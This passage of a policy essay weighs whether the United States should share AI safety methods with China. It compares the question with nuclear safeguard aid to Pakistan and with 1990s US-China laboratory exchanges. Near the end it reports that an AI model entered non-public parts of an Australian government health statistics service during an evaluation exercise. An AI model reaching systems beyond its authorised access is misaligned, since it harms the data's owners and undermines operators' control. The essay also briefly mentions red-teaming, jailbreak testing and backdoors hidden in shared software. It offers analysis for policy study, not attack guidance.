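Knight and Singer are also encouraged by the example of gene editing. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that he had altered the genes of twin babies without telling the authorities or the public. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind and brought many of its rules into line with those of Europe and North America, "at least on paper." It is much harder for foreigners to know what happens in the laboratories than to read the rules.

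Sheehan expects regular talks to help with this. He writes that American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese assurance, but that over the course of a dialogue they can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That seems plausible, though he acknowledges that the other side could understand a risk and still not act on it.

### Would safer systems encourage riskier use?

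The main objection to sharing is that effective help might lead the recipient to take more risks. Elmgren compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can also let people drive faster. For example, Pakistani commanders who trusted their locks might have kept more weapons assembled and ready to use. Elmgren writes that American policymakers saw this as a reason to withhold PALs. The officials who spoke to Sanger and Broad gave other reasons, so this was probably a secondary concern.

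For AI, the worry is that China would use more reliable and controllable systems in more important roles, including military ones. Elmgren warns that this would make China a stronger competitor, that a somewhat safer but still unreliable military system might set off a crisis, and that a catastrophic accident might spread beyond China's borders.

Hatz describes a related result from a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The risk is particularly high when competitors are closely matched, which makes the finding relevant to the United States and China. A formal model can show that this effect is possible, but not how large it would be in practice.

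The objection holds only if use grows enough to outweigh the gain in safety. If a method makes a serious accident 25 percent less likely each time someone uses an AI system, the expected number of accidents rises only if use grows by more than a third. If use doubles, the expected number rises by half. Sheehan argues that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but his example leaves out how much more the adversary would use the safer model.

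Ding answers the objection in Pakistan's case by arguing that Pakistan would assemble its weapons quickly in a crisis anyway. If so, the locks would not cause this dangerous step, and they would protect the weapons when they were most exposed. In an article that New Age Islam reposted as *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* (2009), David Sanger wrote that American officials worried about such a crisis. They feared militants might provoke a confrontation with India so that Pakistan would move tactical nuclear weapons toward the front, where the weapons would be easier to seize. Some officials suspected this was one motive for the November 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

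Ding's reply is good, but it covers only crises. If having locks led Pakistan to keep its weapons assembled all year, that would add some risk on every ordinary day. The locks would still be worth having if most of the danger came from crises, which seems likely for Pakistan but is hard to establish.

The equivalent reply for AI is that China will deploy the technology widely whether or not Americans help make it safer. This is fairly convincing for commercial products. Chinese companies already release models with weak safeguards, so safety problems do not seem to have held them back much. The reply is less convincing for weapons. A commander has strong reasons not to field a system that might ignore orders or attack the wrong target, and making it more reliable could remove the main reason for restraint. An AI system that follows instructions more dependably is usually also a better product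 and a better weapon, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more effective. The objection is therefore stronger for military AI than it was for Pakistan's warheads.

Safer American AI systems will probably be used more widely, just as safer Chinese ones would, but this is rarely given as a reason for American companies to stop working on safety. Much of the objection to helping China must therefore come from not wanting China to benefit from wider use. That concern is serious, but it is more about competition than accidents.

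Elmgren also considers the reply that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of the same methods. He partly agrees, but thinks a technical lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Work by Toby Ord that Hatz reviews suggests that such leads are hard to protect, since Soviet spies obtained Manhattan Project secrets despite heavy security. Quick rediscovery would make sharing less harmful but also less useful, because China would soon have had the protection anyway.

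### How far China resembles Pakistan

Pakistan was formally a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States and far weaker than it, whereas China is a rival and close behind in AI. A leak would therefore harm Americans more. If PAL technology had improved Pakistan's warheads, India would have had the most to fear, but better Chinese AI would strengthen America's main competitor. The Clinton administration's decision to keep PALs from China is the closer precedent on this point.

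*Cold War Computer Arms Race* argues that academic and economic cooperation during détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, gave the Soviet Union access to technology with both civilian and military uses. It describes a similar pattern in Chinese industrial espionage today. But the cooperation during détente was much broader than explaining the idea of a lock, so the warning applies more to open-ended joint research than to the narrow exchanges on testing that Knight and Singer propose.

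Washington also has less influence over China than it had over Pakistan. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that the United States had put Pakistan under "immense pressure" over its nuclear and missile arsenal, and Pakistan was receiving billions of dollars in American aid. Pakistan still kept American experts out of its bunkers. The most obvious inducement for China would be access to advanced chips, but Sheehan and a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary reject trading chips for safety commitments. Sheehan argues that safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed.

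In other ways, China's strength makes cooperation easier. Chinese researchers can often work from a general idea, as Soviet engineers did with early PALs, so they need less equipment and training than Pakistan received. China also has something to offer in return. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests AI models, though he would not copy its controls on speech. Elmgren noted in 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing. Aid to Pakistan went almost entirely in one direction, and a government as wary of inferior status as China's might find an exchange easier to accept.

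The source of the danger also differs for military AI. The United States and Pakistan both feared that extremists would steal a nuclear weapon, and neither lost anything from better security. The United States and China face a similar shared threat from criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. But much of the danger from military AI comes from the rivalry between the two states, and each has reason to hope that the other's systems work less well than its own. The help that Pakistan accepted is therefore a better precedent for cooperation against misuse than for cooperation on military AI.

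## Which AI safety methods could be shared, and through what contacts

The argument for sharing also depends on the United States being able to share protection without sharing capability. It can do that with a fence, but it is less clear that it can with AI, because some of the best-known safety methods also helped make AI systems useful.

### How safety work can improve capability

Elmgren's RAND commentary gives three examples of dual-use methods, which can serve both a protective purpose and a military or competitive one.

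The first is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce higher-rated answers. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it works for almost any preference. Elmgren points out that the method could teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as values that Americans support.

Tests of cyberattack ability measure how well a model can help someone break into computer systems. A developer who wants a better hacking model could train it on the tasks in these tests.

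Interpretability research is the study of how a model works internally. Its main purpose is to provide evidence that a system is safe to use, but Elmgren writes that its discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. Those designs are no safer, and they especially help developers who lack advanced chips, as many in China do.

These examples call for different policies. Researchers published the basic technique of training on human feedback years ago, so it is too late to keep it from China. A government can keep a particular set of hacking tasks secret while explaining how to run such a test. Interpretability is harder to judge because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to better designs. The phrase "a few cases" suggests that most don't.

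Few safety methods improve safety without also adding capability, so the decision to share one should take into account how much of each it adds. Sheehan favors techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as 25 percent more safety for 2 percent more capability. But the two percentages measure different things, and a government would need some way to compare them.

One way is to convert the gain in capability into time. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year. A 2 percent gain then equals about ten days of progress. The United States would give up about ten days of its lead by sharing the technique and would make Chinese systems 25 percent safer, which looks like a good trade. If the technique made models 20 percent more capable, the United States would give up about three months, enough of a lead to concern Elmgren.

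This calculation assumes that American developers already use the technique and that Chinese developers would not soon find it themselves. If the technique is new to both countries, both gain and the lead hardly changes. The bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure safety or capability, so officials would be comparing two rough guesses.

### Four areas of research compared

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide the dangers of cooperation more finely. They define four risks:

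- The work could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere in the world.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. For example, a joint study of AI cyberattacks might require a country to describe the weak points of its own networks.
- It could give a hostile participant an opening to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

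They then consider how far these risks apply to four areas of research, and judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. These judgments are based on reasoning, not measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area that is safe to work on together could still have little value.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this from discovering new information. Confirming that a developer used a particular dataset reveals less than finding out which datasets it used. Verification resembles the negative guidance that American scientists gave France, because the checker mostly says yes or no to something the other side has already described.

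Verification still has risks. Inspectors at a data center might learn about its security systems, and a dishonest partner might build a flaw into the verification tools so that it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The history of US aid to Pakistan is a reason to temper optimism about verification. China might object to inspectors in its data centers for the same reasons that Pakistan kept Americans away from its weapons. Chinese scientists could probably still help design verification tools long before their government agreed to let foreigners use them in China.

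Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. Bucknall and colleagues' examples include definitions of an AI incident, companies' safety frameworks, and standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. Their main worry about sharing protocols is political, since countries and companies often push for international standards that favor themselves.

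Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Sharing it is riskier because a large computing cluster can train a dangerous model as easily as it can test a safe one. But some infrastructure is fairly harmless, such as Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's general program for running tests on AI models.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testing a model doesn't improve it, but testers often look for ways to get the best performance out of it, and developers can use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," which greatly improved results on many tasks and was later built into some products by developers. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a high score on a test of that ability as a target.

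Differences within each area seem at least as important as differences between areas. A test for biased answers is much safer to share than a test for help with biological weapons, though both are evaluations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, makes a similar distinction. He would let the United States and China discuss how to organize "red teams," groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts that red teams use to extract sensitive data. Singer also co-wrote the 22-author paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so his support for exchanges on testing is not entirely independent of theirs.

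### Sharing a demonstration instead of a finished product

American and Chinese nuclear scientists found a practical way to draw such a line. Between 1994 and 1999, the two countries' weapons laboratories ran a small program of technical exchanges on topics that included protecting nuclear material. Officials approved the topics in advance, and the American organizers briefed their scientists on how to handle sensitive questions.

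At a 1998 workshop, the Americans explained how to choose where to put cameras, gauges and alarms at a storage site. They did not install the equipment at China's working sites, and Chinese scientists could assess those sites themselves. The two sides also built a demonstration facility at a civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans brought metal detectors, cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system, while the Chinese provided the building, the fencing and instruments for measuring nuclear material. The facility let Chinese scientists see how a complete system worked without showing the Americans where China kept its weapons.

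Something similar could work for AI. American researchers could demonstrate a safeguard on an older model or one that anyone can download, and let Chinese companies adapt it to their own systems. This would share a procedure and a proof of concept without requiring either side to give the other access to its newest model.

The weakness of this approach is that it leaves the rest of the work to the recipient. China reportedly still lacks many parts of a modern system for monitoring nuclear material, partly because of the cost and partly because the exchanges ended. A safeguard that works on an old AI model may also fail on a more capable one, and the Americans might not find out.

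Encryption is another precedent. The US government chose its Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition, in which cryptographers from around the world tried to break the candidate designs. Because so many independent experts had examined the winning design, users in other countries could trust it without trusting the US government. But intelligence agencies have subverted encryption standards from inside the process that sets them, so Chinese engineers would have good reason to check any safety standard carefully, even one that Americans offered in good faith.

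### Four AI methods in Ding's table

Ding's distinction between basic and complex technologies can help sort AI methods. The classifications below apply his theory to AI and are not his own findings.

| Method | Technology | Contact the theory requires | Closest nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report form | Basic | Weak | Fence |
| Published testing protocol | Basic | Weak | Fence, or the idea of an early PAL |
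| Dangerous-biology test questions | Basic, but sensitive | Weak | None |
| Full safety-training pipeline | Complex | Strong | Modern PAL |

An incident-report form might have fields for what happened, which model was involved and whether the danger is over. Filling it in could be embarrassing, but the blank form, like a fence, is separate from what it protects and contains no information about how anyone builds AI.

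A testing protocol describes a procedure, such as how many times to attempt a jailbreak and who should grade the results. Competent engineers can write their own version once they understand the idea, just as they could design their own early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

The biology questions don't fit the theory well. They are a file that anyone can copy and use without help, so they count as basic under Ding's definition, and his theory gives no reason why weak contact should prevent the United States from sharing them. But the danger of sharing them comes from their content. The questions and their answers might show which steps matter most in making a pathogen, and a developer could train a model to do better on them.

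Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure testing environments that keep the test data private. A Chinese company might use one to learn its model's score without seeing the questions, provided it trusted that the environment would not copy the model.

A full safety-training pipeline is the closest match to a modern PAL. It includes training data, human ratings, code and tests, all fitted to one company's model. To make it work on a Chinese model, engineers from both sides would probably have to discuss how they train their systems, which is among their most valuable information. They would also need tacit knowledge, such as which warning signs during training deserve attention. Ding's theory suggests that they could share such knowledge only after years of working together.

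The comparison with nuclear hardware fails in at least two ways, one of which is that software costs almost nothing to copy. The United States could decide how many helicopters and detectors to supply to Pakistan, but if it gave a safety program to one Chinese laboratory, every other laboratory, including military ones, could soon have it. Sharing a purely protective method would therefore cost very little, but mistakenly sharing a dual-use method could not be undone.

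Many AI safety methods are already public, whereas PALs were a government secret. Private companies and academics developed much of AI safety and often published their work without asking any government. Several leading companies have published their safety frameworks, and Inspect is free to download. Washington therefore mostly has to decide whether to share what remains unpublished, such as sensitive test questions and the practical experience of people who train the best models. It is uncertain how much that experience matters, since good engineers can often reproduce a published method by trial and error.

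### Whether the two countries have enough contact

American and Chinese AI researchers know each other much better than American and Pakistani weapons engineers did. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China became the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they don't show whether these ties have since weakened.

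Western and Chinese scientists also meet unofficially through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Venice, they named verification as a possible area for joint work. The United States and China also took part in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024, a 30-country effort to summarize what scientists know about the risks.

These contacts are useful, but they may not be the kind that Ding's theory requires for complex technology. Engineers at the leading AI companies have the most relevant tacit knowledge. Friendships between professors help these engineers only indirectly, and because their companies compete, they have commercial as well as national reasons for secrecy.

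Official contact has been more limited. The first US-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Singer says they made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, so engineers from the two countries had no chance to build working relationships.

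That November, Presidents Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment that did not require either side to share technology.

Talks resumed in 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, China's commerce ministry said the first session had taken place during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting suggests trade officials had a large role. It could also tempt both sides to bargain over safety, tariffs and chips together, which Sheehan warns against.

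Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

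Much about the channel remained undecided in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China did not mention them in its public summary. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

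OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might well suspect espionage, and a quick explanation would be valuable.

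An agreed form for reporting AI incidents would therefore be a sensible early project. It would require little trust and reveal little about capability, and the two governments already have a channel for which they need such a form. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend a common definition of an AI incident, with rules about what to report and to whom.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests they still disagreed about international rules. But Bessent said on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on November 28 that neither government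 had explained how this would work. It is also unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue due that month took place.

By Ding's standard, the present contact is probably enough to share forms and protocols but not a full safety-training pipeline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI companies on the talks, which could bring in some of the engineers missing from the official contacts.

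Those engineers would need political protection. The nuclear laboratories ended their exchanges with China after a congressional report in 1999 alleged that the exchanges had enabled Chinese spying. Critics have since discredited many of the report's main claims, but the exchanges did not resume. A similar accusation could end an AI exchange, even if the engineers had followed every rule.
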